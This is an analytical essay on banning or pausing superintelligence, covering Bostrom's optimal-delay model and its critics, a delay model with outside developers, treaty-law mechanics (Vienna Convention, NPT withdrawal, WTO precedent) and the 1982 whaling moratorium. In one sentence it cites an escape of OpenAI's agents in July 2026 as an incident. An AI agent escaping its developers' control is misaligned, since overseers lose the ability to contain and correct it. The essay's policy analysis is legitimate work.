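| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
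| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. Waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a short delay is enough if it is very fast. With no safety progress at all, launching immediately is the best choice in the basic model even at a 95% risk of death, because waiting would not lower that risk and more people would die of other causes in the meantime.

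The optimal delay depends heavily on the model's assumptions. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the optimal delay in the basic model is zero. It rises to 29 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, because the distant centuries of extra life then count for little. It returns to zero if life after the launch would also be twice as good.

Bostrom doesn't claim that his results settle policy. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves the long-term survival of humanity for later work. He thinks a leading company that paused to use its head start for safety work would do relatively little harm, and that its pause would end when a competitor caught up. A strict worldwide ban could prevent AI work from moving to less careful countries, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent.

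### Critics of the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects most strongly to the omission of future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Carlsmith also calls ignoring them a glaring moral omission. If extinction matters partly because it would prevent billions of later lives, delay becomes much more attractive, since waiting a few years would do those people little harm and might allow them to exist.

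Haggstrom adds that most people would never accept a large chance of being killed by AI in return for a chance of living a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a calculation of each person's own life-years omits other things people want, such as for their children to be happy and the world not to end.

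In the same discussion, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom replied that he sees the interests of existing people as only one part of ethics, but one worth analysing separately. He also argued that governments already give people in the distant future very little weight. Habryka answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and much further ahead for nuclear waste.

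Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general argument for going faster. Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, did summarise it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he also noted that a pause might make sense near the end.

Another problem, which doesn't depend on ethics, is that Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of death each year. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own daily figure. Most people's risk is low now and will be much higher when they are old. Carlsmith instead uses about 0.75% a year and thinks Bostrom's rate is too high in a way that matters.

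Bostrom's formula shows how much this matters. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the starting risk, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the answer is to launch at once. For a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105. With a death rate of 2.5%, the bracket comes to 0.54, so there should be no delay. With 0.75%, it comes to 1.66, and the best delay is almost five years. The lower rate would be too low for a wait of several decades, in which today's population would grow old, but it is the better one for a wait of a few years.

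### Medicine, growth and other dangers

The losses from a ban also depend on what it leaves legal. MIRI's draft makes exceptions for medical technology, so some cures might still arrive. Carlsmith thinks that narrow or less independent systems could provide many of the benefits people want from superintelligence, though he expects that relying on them would sacrifice more of those benefits than their advocates hope. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Bostrom fears that a recession caused by a pause could increase conflict by making people see the economy as a fight over fixed resources.

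For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, the main drawback of waiting is that some other catastrophe, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could happen in the meantime. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. A safe superintelligence might greatly reduce the risk, so delaying it would leave humanity exposed for longer. The yearly risk could also rise during a ban if existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

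Carlsmith concludes that delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose interests count. He thinks delay should easily achieve this for years, though maybe not for decades. He criticises supporters who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety, because the last small reduction in risk may take longer than it is worth.

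People also differ in what they stand to gain. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch. This could make a treaty harder to agree on, since heads of government are often old.

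### Authoritarian control with and without a ban

Enforcing a ban could require dangerous powers. Inspectors can monitor chips by visiting a limited number of factories and data centres, but to detect secret research on algorithms, governments might have to watch what thousands of programmers read, write and discuss. Being highly confident that nobody was doing such research would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds much more frightening than chip controls. He also worries that one country, or a single international project, would gain control of the most advanced AI while preventing everyone else from developing it. Bostrom warns that if a ban exempted national security work, AI could move from companies to armies, with less public oversight.

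Unrestricted development could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues warn that AI used for surveillance, propaganda and policing could allow extreme concentrations of power, and a government that controlled the first superintelligence might be able to dominate other governments permanently. Carlsmith points out that even states that don't worry about alignment might join a ban to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy.

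A ban could still favor authoritarian states, because democracies might obey it more strictly or lose a lead they would otherwise have kept. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and create some authoritarian risk, although they think the present course creates more. Carlsmith believes safety campaigners have been too reluctant to discuss this trade-off.

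The danger to freedom probably rises with the length of the ban. For a few years, states might rely mostly on chip controls, which are intrusive for companies but affect few private citizens. As algorithms improve, chip controls work less well, and governments would have more reason to monitor research.

### A simple model of delay

In a model with numbers assumed for illustration, building superintelligence today would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and each year of delay would cut the remaining risk by a tenth. After *t* years, the risk would be 10% × 0.9ᵗ. The first year of delay would remove 1 percentage point of risk, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81.

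Each year also has a cost, measured as the extra risk of catastrophe that people would accept to avoid the wait. For someone concerned with humanity's long-term survival, Carlsmith's figure for other catastrophes suggests a cost of 0.1 points. For someone who counts only the people now alive, his death rate suggests 0.75 points. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it costs. At the lower cost, the best delay is 22 years, and at the higher cost it is three. (Bostrom's formula gave almost five years for the same death rate, partly because it gives credit for the years people live while they wait.)

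Now suppose a country outside the treaty might build the system during the ban. This developer is less careful and learns nothing from the safety work, so its system carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance each year that it succeeds, the total for one year's delay at the lower cost is

(0.05 × 20) + (0.95 × 9) + 0.1 = 9.65 points.

This is slightly better than the 10 points from building now. With a 10% chance of outside success, the total rises to 10.2, so delay makes things worse. The table gives the best length of delay in whole years.

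| Yearly chance that an outsider succeeds | Best delay at a yearly cost of 0.1 points | Best delay at a yearly cost of 0.75 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 years | 3 years |
| 1% | 13 years | 2 years |
| 2% | 9 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 3 years | None |
| 10% | None | None |

Several inputs can reverse the answer:

- *The cost of waiting.* If a year costs more than 1 point, no delay is worthwhile even when everyone obeys.
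- *The starting risk.* At 1% instead of 10%, the first year removes only 0.1 points, so delay gains nothing even at the lower cost.
- *The pace of safety work.* The same is true if the starting risk is 10% but falls by only 1% a year.
- *The chance of an outsider.* Any delay becomes harmful when this exceeds about 8% a year at the lower cost, or 2.3% at the higher one.
- *A sudden jump at the end.* With no outsiders and the lower cost, a five-year delay gains about 3.6 points. If the build-up of chips and ideas added more risk than that, it would have been better not to wait.

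The outsider's carelessness matters as much as its chance of success. If its system carried a 10% risk instead of 20%, a 10% yearly chance that it succeeds would no longer rule out delay, and the best wait would be six years at the lower assumed loss from delay. A race is a strong reason to hurry only if outsiders are much more dangerous than the developers who would stop.

The model also assumes that once a careful developer launches successfully, its system would somehow prevent a careless outsider from causing a catastrophe later. If it would not, the outsider remains a threat whether or not anyone waits, and the benefit of hurrying is smaller than the table indicates.

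The pace of safety work is probably the hardest input to estimate, and it depends on the ban itself. If a government stopped large training runs but gave safety researchers chips and access to the best existing models, it might cut the risk by a tenth or more each year. Stopping most research on algorithms as well would make the ban harder to evade, but could leave safety researchers with much less to do.

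## What a temporary prohibition means in treaty law

States that think a few years of delay worthwhile can agree to a temporary ban, which binds its parties as fully as a permanent one while it is in force. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith, with no exception for treaties that will expire. The United States has never ratified the convention, but a United Nations trade agency describes it as a codification of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

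Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for five years. A government that allows such a run in the final week still breaks the treaty, and the ban's expiry a few days later does not erase the violation. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the end of a treaty releases the parties from future duties but leaves intact the legal consequences of what they did before. Drafters therefore have to preserve any duties that should outlast the ban. For example, if inspectors had learned how a company trains its models, their governments' duty to keep that information secret could end with the ban unless the text preserved it.

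### Prohibition, moratorium, suspension and pause

Campaigners and journalists use several words for a halt as if they meant the same thing, but the legal effects are very different.

| Term | What stops | Who has a legal duty | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition in a treaty | The forbidden activity | The parties | As the treaty provides, or when all parties agree |
| Moratorium | The activity, for a time | Depends on the instrument that creates it | Depends on the instrument |
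| Suspension of a treaty | The duties in the treaty | Nobody, as far as the suspension reaches | The parties resume the treaty |
| Provisional measure | An activity with uncertain risks | Whoever is subject to the authority that imposes it | The authority reviews it or makes a final decision |
| Voluntary pause | The activity | Nobody | Whoever promised it changes their mind |

The term "moratorium" has no fixed legal force. It can refer to a binding treaty rule, such as the moratorium on commercial whaling, or to a voluntary pause that several companies announce.

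"Suspension" is the easiest of these words to misread, because it can apply either to AI development or to the treaty that restricts it. Suspending development means that developers stop training. If Washington and Beijing suspended a superintelligence agreement, however, developers could start training again.

### The seabed resolution of 1969

A text can sound binding without being so. For example, the UN General Assembly addressed deep-sea mining in *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (December 1969). It declared that, until states set up an international regime for the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, states and persons "are bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" of the area's resources.

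This resolution has nearly everything a conditional ban needs, since it forbids an activity, covers companies as well as governments, and lasts until a condition is met. Its wording could be adapted to ban superintelligence with few changes. But under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can generally only recommend action to states, and using the word "bound" in a resolution does not change that. Resolutions can serve as evidence that states already accept a customary rule, but this one was weak evidence because only 62 of the 118 participating states voted for it, with 28 against and 28 abstaining.

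If the same 62 states had put the sentence in a treaty and brought it into force, it would have bound only them. The General Assembly could probably call for a halt to superintelligence much sooner than states could negotiate a treaty. The call might embarrass a government that ignored it, but that government would not be breaking the law by doing so.

The 1969 resolution's condition for lifting the prohibition was also unclear. States adopted a seabed regime in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, but the convention did not enter into force until 1994. Lawyers could argue that the regime was "established" in either year.

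### What "until safety is shown" would mean

A hypothetical clause might read, "No party shall carry out or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP until such systems are shown to be safe." The duty of good faith would extend beyond the numerical limit. If a government helped its leading company rent chips for such a run in a country outside the treaty, it might argue that no large run had taken place on its own territory. But it would have trouble defending this as good-faith performance of a promise not to "permit" such runs.

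Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, parties must read a treaty's terms in their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The ordinary meaning of "safe" allows some risk, since people call airliners safe. The context includes the preamble, which could affect how long the ban lasts. A state that wanted to continue the ban because new systems would put accountants out of work would have a reasonable argument if the preamble mentioned economic disruption as well as human extinction, but a weak one if it mentioned only extinction.

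Article 31 also gives weight to the parties' later agreements about how to interpret a treaty. The parties could sign the treaty before anyone knows how to test a superintelligence, then agree years later that passing certain tests counts as being "shown to be safe". They could also define "safe" in the treaty itself, and that definition would prevail over ordinary usage.

Translation could cause disagreement about the word "safe". The usual Chinese word for it, *ānquán*, covers both safety and security. If the English and Chinese texts were equally authoritative, Chinese negotiators might say that a model vulnerable to theft had not met the condition, while American negotiators said that theft was a separate matter. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties must adopt the meaning that best reconciles the two texts, given the treaty's purpose. That would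 probably favour the wider meaning, but it would be much better to define the term in the treaty.

Neither language version of the clause identifies who must be convinced. This is its most serious defect, and the Vienna Convention has no general rule that would fill the gap.

### Before the ban takes effect

Under Article 18, signatories would have a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose even before the ban began. This duty would apply most clearly to a signatory that tried to finish a superintelligence before the deadline, because success would leave the treaty with little to prevent. It is less clear whether the duty would rule out a training run only slightly above the future limit, since the ban would still be worth having afterwards.

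The model from such a run would not ordinarily become illegal later either. Under Article 28, a treaty does not apply to acts a state completed before the treaty took effect for it, unless the parties intended otherwise. A long wait between signature and entry into force therefore gives developers a reason to hurry. States that have already ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose during the wait, but only as long as its entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

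Provisional application would close most of the gap, because states would obey the ban while their parliaments considered it. But leaving would be easy, because unless the states agree otherwise, Article 25 lets any of them stop applying the treaty by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

### Ending the ban or leaving it

Under Article 54, a treaty can end in accordance with its own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. The parties to a ban "until safety is shown" could therefore end it unanimously even if nobody had shown that the systems were safe. A lifting condition protects each government from the others, but it does not protect the public if all of them change their minds.

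All the parties together could suspend a superintelligence ban under Article 57 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, either for everyone or for one state. They might do this for a month to allow a supervised experiment in safety research, after which the full ban would resume. Article 58 lets a smaller group of parties suspend a treaty among themselves only if this does not affect the other parties' rights and is compatible with the treaty's purpose. The United States and China could not use it to release each other from the ban, because every other party would share the risk.

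Whether one party could leave depends on small differences in the treaty's text. Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on either termination or withdrawal. A party cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and a party that may leave must give at least twelve months' notice. But if the treaty as a whole ends once safety is shown, it has a provision on termination, so on the wording of Article 56 a party could not rely on an implied right to leave. It would have to wait until the condition was met or every party consented.

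Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes conditions that end an agreement from conditions that only relax it, for example by raising a limit on training. If safety findings only raised the limit and the treaty otherwise continued, it would arguably have no provision on termination, so Article 56 would apply. Two drafts with almost the same condition could therefore give different rights to a government that wants to leave. A withdrawal clause would remove the doubt about those rights.

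### After a violation

Article 60 defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run at a hundred times the limit would qualify, but a report filed two weeks late probably would not.

Under Article 60, the other parties can respond to a material breach by unanimously suspending or ending the treaty, either with the violator alone or for everyone. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the treaty is one in which a material breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any innocent party may also suspend its own obligations. An AI ban would very likely be such a treaty, because a state that secretly approaches superintelligence threatens every state that has stopped.

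This remedy is poorly suited to the purpose of a ban. If one party cheats, the law permits the others to develop the banned systems too, and the treaty could collapse just when a dangerous project has been discovered. A treaty's own provisions on breaches take precedence over Article 60, so drafters could require the other parties to keep observing the ban for a set period while inspectors try to stop the project. Frightened governments might not obey such a provision.

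### When circumstances change

A party might also argue that circumstances had changed too much for the treaty to still bind it. Article 62 allows this argument only under deliberately strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the duties they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

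Finke finds it hard to predict which changes would qualify, but suggests that one likely case is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. This would be a powerful political reason to leave, but it looks weak under Article 62. Drafters of AI treaties already discuss outsiders at length, so it would be hard to call the danger unforeseen. A party's duty to refrain from large training runs would also stay the same, even though refraining had become much more dangerous.

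New scientific knowledge probably would not justify leaving the treaty either. Hungary tried to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams across the Danube, partly because of advances in environmental knowledge. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the argument and held that such developments were not completely unforeseen. The parties to a treaty that bans AI systems until researchers make them safe would expect progress in safety research. A state that believed the problem was solved would therefore have to rely on the treaty's condition for lifting the ban.

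### Withdrawal for extraordinary events

Because the general rules make leaving so hard, governments often insist on a right to withdraw. The best-known model is Article X of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events", related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. (Finke gives the period as six months, which is a mistake.)

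The words "if it decides" leave the decision to withdraw largely to the withdrawing state. Other parties can call its reasons false or trivial, but no court or council has to approve them first. The table compares Article X with other withdrawal clauses that Finke surveys.

| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Notice | Parties that have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea |
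| Biological Weapons Convention | Extraordinary events | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Extraordinary events | 12 months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | None needed | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |

Under the nuclear weapons prohibition, a state that is fighting a war when its withdrawal notice expires remains bound until the war is over.

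North Korea's exit from the NPT shows how a notice period can be disputed. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing hostile American policy and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It argued that only one day of notice remained. Its critics replied that it had cancelled the first notice in 1993 and had to give a full three months' notice again. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no rule on suspending one.

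The argument about days stopped mattering in practice by April 2003, when three months had passed on either count. States continued to dispute whether North Korea's reasons were adequate and whether a country accused of breaking the treaty could escape by leaving it. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite these disputes. According to Finke, many states still do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States regards North Korea as in violation.

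An AI treaty with a similar clause would face a worse problem of evidence. A government might say that a country outside the treaty was close to superintelligence, but that publishing the evidence would expose its own spies. The other parties would have only months to decide whether that government was telling the truth.

Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on how fast an outsider could catch up. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so parties that gave notice when an outsider began building should be able to stay ahead. But a party that wanted to leave for selfish reasons could build its own data centre in that time, unless the treaty also banned preparations. Its rivals would see the notice and might do the same, so one withdrawal could end the ban for everyone.

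A longer notice period would make such a rush less attractive, but it might also lead a nervous government to stay out of the treaty, or to cheat instead of giving notice. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically build frontier AI. That seems right in principle, though the major powers may refuse to sign a national security treaty without a withdrawal clause.

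### Provisional restrictions in trade law

The most developed law on restricting something while the science is uncertain concerns food and farming. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food and pests. Governments must normally base these rules on a risk assessment, but Article 5.7 lets them adopt provisional rules when they do not have enough evidence for one.

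The SPS Agreement is a useful analogy because WTO panels have had to decide what obligations a government has to others while it keeps a supposedly temporary ban in place. The agreement does not govern AI treaties, and it limits the trade restrictions a government may impose, whereas an AI treaty would require governments to impose a restriction.

A provisional measure under Article 5.7 must meet four requirements, which Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, set out:

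1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information it has.
3. The government seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A ban on superintelligence would probably meet the first requirement, since nobody can yet do a proper risk assessment of such a system. Incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would be pertinent information for the second. The third would change most of the existing proposals, because governments would have to fund, or at least organise, safety research for as long as they kept the ban. The fourth would prevent them from leaving the ban in place without reviewing it.

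It is less clear what should happen to a ban when a government neglects the research. Lang (2008) argues that the neglect should then count as the violation, not the restriction. This is sensible for AI, because a government's neglect is a good reason to make it do the research but does not make an untested superintelligence any safer.

### The 2006 ruling on genetically modified crops

In May 2003, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that Europe had stopped approving genetically modified crops. The European Communities, as the EU was then known at the WTO, denied that any moratorium existed. A WTO panel (2006) found that one had been in effect from June 1999 to August 2003, though nobody had formally adopted it. According to the case summary *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, five member states, the European Commission or both had prevented final decisions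 on applications.

The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to postpone decisions, not as a health measure, so the requirement of a scientific basis did not apply. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe. Europe still lost, because the SPS Agreement requires governments to complete their approval procedures "without undue delay", and the panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined.

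Whether a delay was undue depended more on its reason than its length. An application for a modified potato had been pending for more than seven years, but the complaining countries had not sufficiently shown that this delay was undue. Oliva and Zarrilli explain that a government may take the time it reasonably needs to decide with adequate confidence whether a product meets its requirements.

The panel did not accept Europe's two general reasons for waiting. Europe argued that its laws on labelling and tracing modified crops were inadequate, and the panel answered that regulators could have attached extra requirements to each approval. Europe also argued that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that governments may be cautious, but it thought that caution without limits would "swallow the discipline", and that incomplete science had not stopped regulators from deciding on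 each application.

Several European countries had also banned crops that the European Communities had already approved. Europe defended these bans under Article 5.7, but they failed its first requirement because European scientists had completed risk assessments of the crops, which showed that there was enough evidence to assess them. The panel held that an assessment still counts even if a government finds it too imprecise. A government could rely on a dissenting scientific view only if it was part of the assessment.

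Oliva and Zarrilli warn that once one WTO member has assessed a risk, the others might no longer be able to call the evidence insufficient. A similar rule in an AI treaty would be dangerous, because the most optimistic government could publish a favourable assessment of its own model and undermine other governments' case for waiting.

Later law is more favorable to precaution. In *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, Howse and Horn expected a later appeal about hormone-treated beef to reduce the importance of some of the panel's findings. Mercurio and Shao (2010) examine that appeal, in which the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that new evidence can make previously sufficient science insufficient. An AI treaty would need the same principle to let parties reimpose a ban after discovering an unexpected failure.

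The WTO panel in the case called the legal status of the precautionary principle "unsettled" and declined to rule on it. It also quoted an earlier ruling, which said that responsible governments commonly act prudently when they face a risk of irreversible harm to human health.

The ruling also did not quickly open every European market. The European Commission chose not to appeal, and the WTO adopted the panel's report in November 2006. A month later, the Commission asked the member states to make Austria lift its bans on two varieties of modified maize, but only four of the 25 supported the request.

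### One ban under three default rules

The default rule determines what happens when the parties cannot agree. The invented clause on training runs could have any of three endings:

- *It lapses on a date.* The ban ends after five years unless two-thirds of the parties vote to extend it.
- *It continues until a vote.* The ban lasts until two-thirds of the parties vote to end it.
- *It ends when a condition is met.* The ban lasts until such systems are shown to be safe.

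Suppose the treaty has 20 parties, so a two-thirds majority is 14 votes. Five years later, the parties disagree about whether to lift the ban.

| Default rule | 12 parties want to lift it, 8 to keep it | 8 parties want to lift it, 12 to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses on a date | It ends | It ends |
| Continues until a vote | It stays | It stays |
| Ends when a condition is met | Disputed | Disputed |

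In both votes, the result depends on the default rule rather than the majority. Any seven parties can end a ban that lapses on a set date by refusing to extend it, while any seven can keep a ban in force if it continues until parties vote to end it. A state that fears superintelligence more than delay should therefore want the ban to continue by default, and a state that fears a permanent ban should want an expiry date.

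If a ban ends on a set date, everyone can tell when it is over. But Finke notes that developers who expect the ban to lapse can spend its final years preparing to expand, and that lobbyists can work toward the deadline. A set date also doesn't depend on the progress of safety research. Five years might be far too short or, if AI does most of the research, longer than necessary.

Finke nevertheless recommends an agreement with a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Since an extension would need their consent, the ban seems to lapse by default, which is risky if they are deadlocked because the science is unclear.

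The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its parties to meet after 25 years and decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This precedent may encourage supporters of an AI ban, but it will worry any government that wants a guarantee that the ban will end.

Of the three, only a ban that ends when a condition is met depends directly on safety. Such a ban has little precedent. None of the arms and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets specific criteria that would end the whole treaty once the parties met them.

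### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it probably would be for a superintelligence. In that case, a ban that lasts "until such systems are shown to be safe" would stay in force, while a ban that expires "unless such systems are shown to be dangerous" would end.

WTO law puts the burden of proof on the country that challenges a provisional measure. The 2006 panel regarded Article 5.7 as a right, not an exception, so the challenger had to prove that the measure failed one of the four requirements. An AI treaty could similarly put the burden of proof on whoever wants to lift the ban.

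There is also a practical reason to place the burden of proof on the state that wants to train a powerful system. That state can usually obtain the developer's test results, while its rivals cannot. It would have to disclose those results to get permission, whereas it could win by keeping them secret if the objectors had the burden.

The main objection is that safety can never be completely proved, so a government that wanted a permanent ban could always ask for one more test. The 2006 panel criticised something similar in Europe's open-ended delay. The treaty would therefore have to specify what evidence of safety is enough.

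The treaty would also need a standard of proof that suits the danger. Civil courts in many countries ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. A system with a 60% chance of being safe would pass that test despite a 40% chance of catastrophe. "Beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard in the 2023 open letter, is much stricter, but people could still disagree about which doubts are reasonable. A maximum acceptable risk, such as 1 in 10,000 a year, would be more precise if the risk could be estimated.

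### If the parties disagree about the condition

If the treaty doesn't say who decides whether a system is safe, each government has to interpret the clause for itself. The United States could then announce that its researchers have shown their new system to be safe and resume large training runs, and China could disagree that they had shown this.

If the Americans are right, the ban is over and China may train as well. If they are wrong, they have committed a material breach, and China can probably invoke Article 60 to suspend its own obligations. Either way, both countries could end up training even though no one has settled whether the system is safe.

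The general procedures are too slow to prevent this. Under Articles 65 and 66 of the Vienna Convention, a party that invokes a ground for ending or suspending a treaty must notify the others and normally wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties have twelve months to find a solution before any of them can begin conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. On METR's measure, AI systems' time horizons grow about tenfold in that time. Lawyers could also dispute whether these articles apply when a treaty ends by its own terms.

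Drafters could avoid most of the trouble by stating that the ban stays in force until a named body, or an agreed majority of the parties, finds that the condition has been met. A state that resumed training before the finding would then clearly be in breach, however good its evidence. But if the parties make the finding by vote, the conditional ban works much like one that lasts until the parties vote to end it. Seven of the 20 parties could keep it in force by voting no, even if they privately believed that the system was safe.

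## How earlier temporary prohibitions ended or lasted

A large minority of governments has kept a supposedly temporary ban on commercial whaling in force. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, which administers the main whaling treaty, voted to set every commercial catch limit at zero. It promised to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. Its scientists had completed a method for setting safe catches by 1994, but the limits are still zero in 2026.

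### The whaling vote of 1982

The founders of the 1946 whaling treaty wanted to conserve whales partly so that the industry could keep hunting them. The Commission can amend the treaty's detailed rules, which are in a schedule, by three-quarters of the votes cast. Article V, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, requires these amendments to be based on scientific findings.

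In 1972, a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, which then had 14 members, rejected the idea by six votes to four. By July 1982 it had 39 members, and most of the newcomers wanted to protect whales. That month the Commission adopted a Seychelles proposal to halt commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, according to the US House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). Abstentions did not count, so the proposal had 78% of the vote.

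The new rule, paragraph 10(e) of the schedule, set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season, which gave the industry three years to wind down. It also committed the Commission to "undertake a comprehensive assessment" of the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider other limits. (A stock is a group of whales of one species living in a particular area.)

Congressional staff who attended the meeting explained that the sponsors wrote the ban as a set of zero limits so that whaling countries would need a three-quarters majority to raise the limit for any stock, and so would bear the burden of proof. The Netherlands had proposed limiting the ban to ten years but withdrew the proposal before the vote. Under that proposal, the ban would have lapsed in the mid-1990s unless renewed, and just over a quarter of the votes could have blocked renewal.

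At the same meeting, the three-quarters rule left minke whales in the north-eastern Atlantic with no catch limit for the coming season. Members voted 14 to 5 for one limit and 10 to 4 for a slightly higher one, but both proposals fell just short of three-quarters. Norway nevertheless promised to follow the scientists' advice. Once the zero limits took effect, a failure to agree would instead mean that nobody bound by them could hunt commercially.

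In return for their victory, the sponsors abstained when the whaling countries restored higher limits for the next season. The new total was only about 2,000 whales below the existing 14,000.

In 1982, Japan's delegate complained that no scientist had recommended a total ban on whaling that year. Supporters answered that the data were too poor to set safe limits, partly because whaling countries had supplied incomplete figures. Antigua's delegate instead called the humane treatment of whales the overriding concern. Twenty years later, the International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) listed both scientific uncertainty and "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling" among the causes of the decision. A government that thought it wrong to kill whales had no reason to vote for higher limits when the science improved.

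### The assessment and the catch-limit procedure

The Commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, which calculates catch limits from past catches and surveys of whale numbers. They designed it to work with the limited information they expected to have, because an earlier method had needed facts about whale populations that nobody could establish. They then tested it in computer simulations to see whether it would protect whales even when the data were wrong.

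The 1990 deadline passed without new limits. The limits stayed at zero because paragraph 10(e) required the Commission only to make an assessment and "consider" a change, and had no provision for a missed deadline. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) maintains that the Commission was legally obliged to consider changing the ban and never properly did so.

In its 1994 *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme*, the International Whaling Commission accepted that the procedure completed "the main scientific component" of a future system for managing whaling. But it barred anyone from using the procedure until members had agreed on the rest of the system, including inspectors and observers.

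The Commission had good reason to want inspectors, because it had just learned that the Soviet Union had greatly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. Even a scientifically perfect catch limit does not protect whales if crews lie about how many they kill.

Members never agreed on the inspections. In 2001 they were still arguing about how many international observers to put on ships, how to track the ships, whether to keep a DNA record of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2007 they recognised that they had reached an impasse, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 October 2016* (2016). Meanwhile, the ban needed no vote to continue. In the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998), for example, officials updated the dates in the tables of catch limits and left the zeros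 in place because members had not changed the limits.

Whaling countries have grounds to complain that scientists did the work that the whaling ban was meant to allow time for, and that opponents of whaling then found another reason to keep the ban. The opponents can reasonably reply that safe whaling always required honest reporting, which the whaling countries had not guaranteed. Parties to an AI ban could have the same argument if researchers solved alignment but governments could not agree on how to inspect one another's laboratories.

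### Norway, Iceland and Japan

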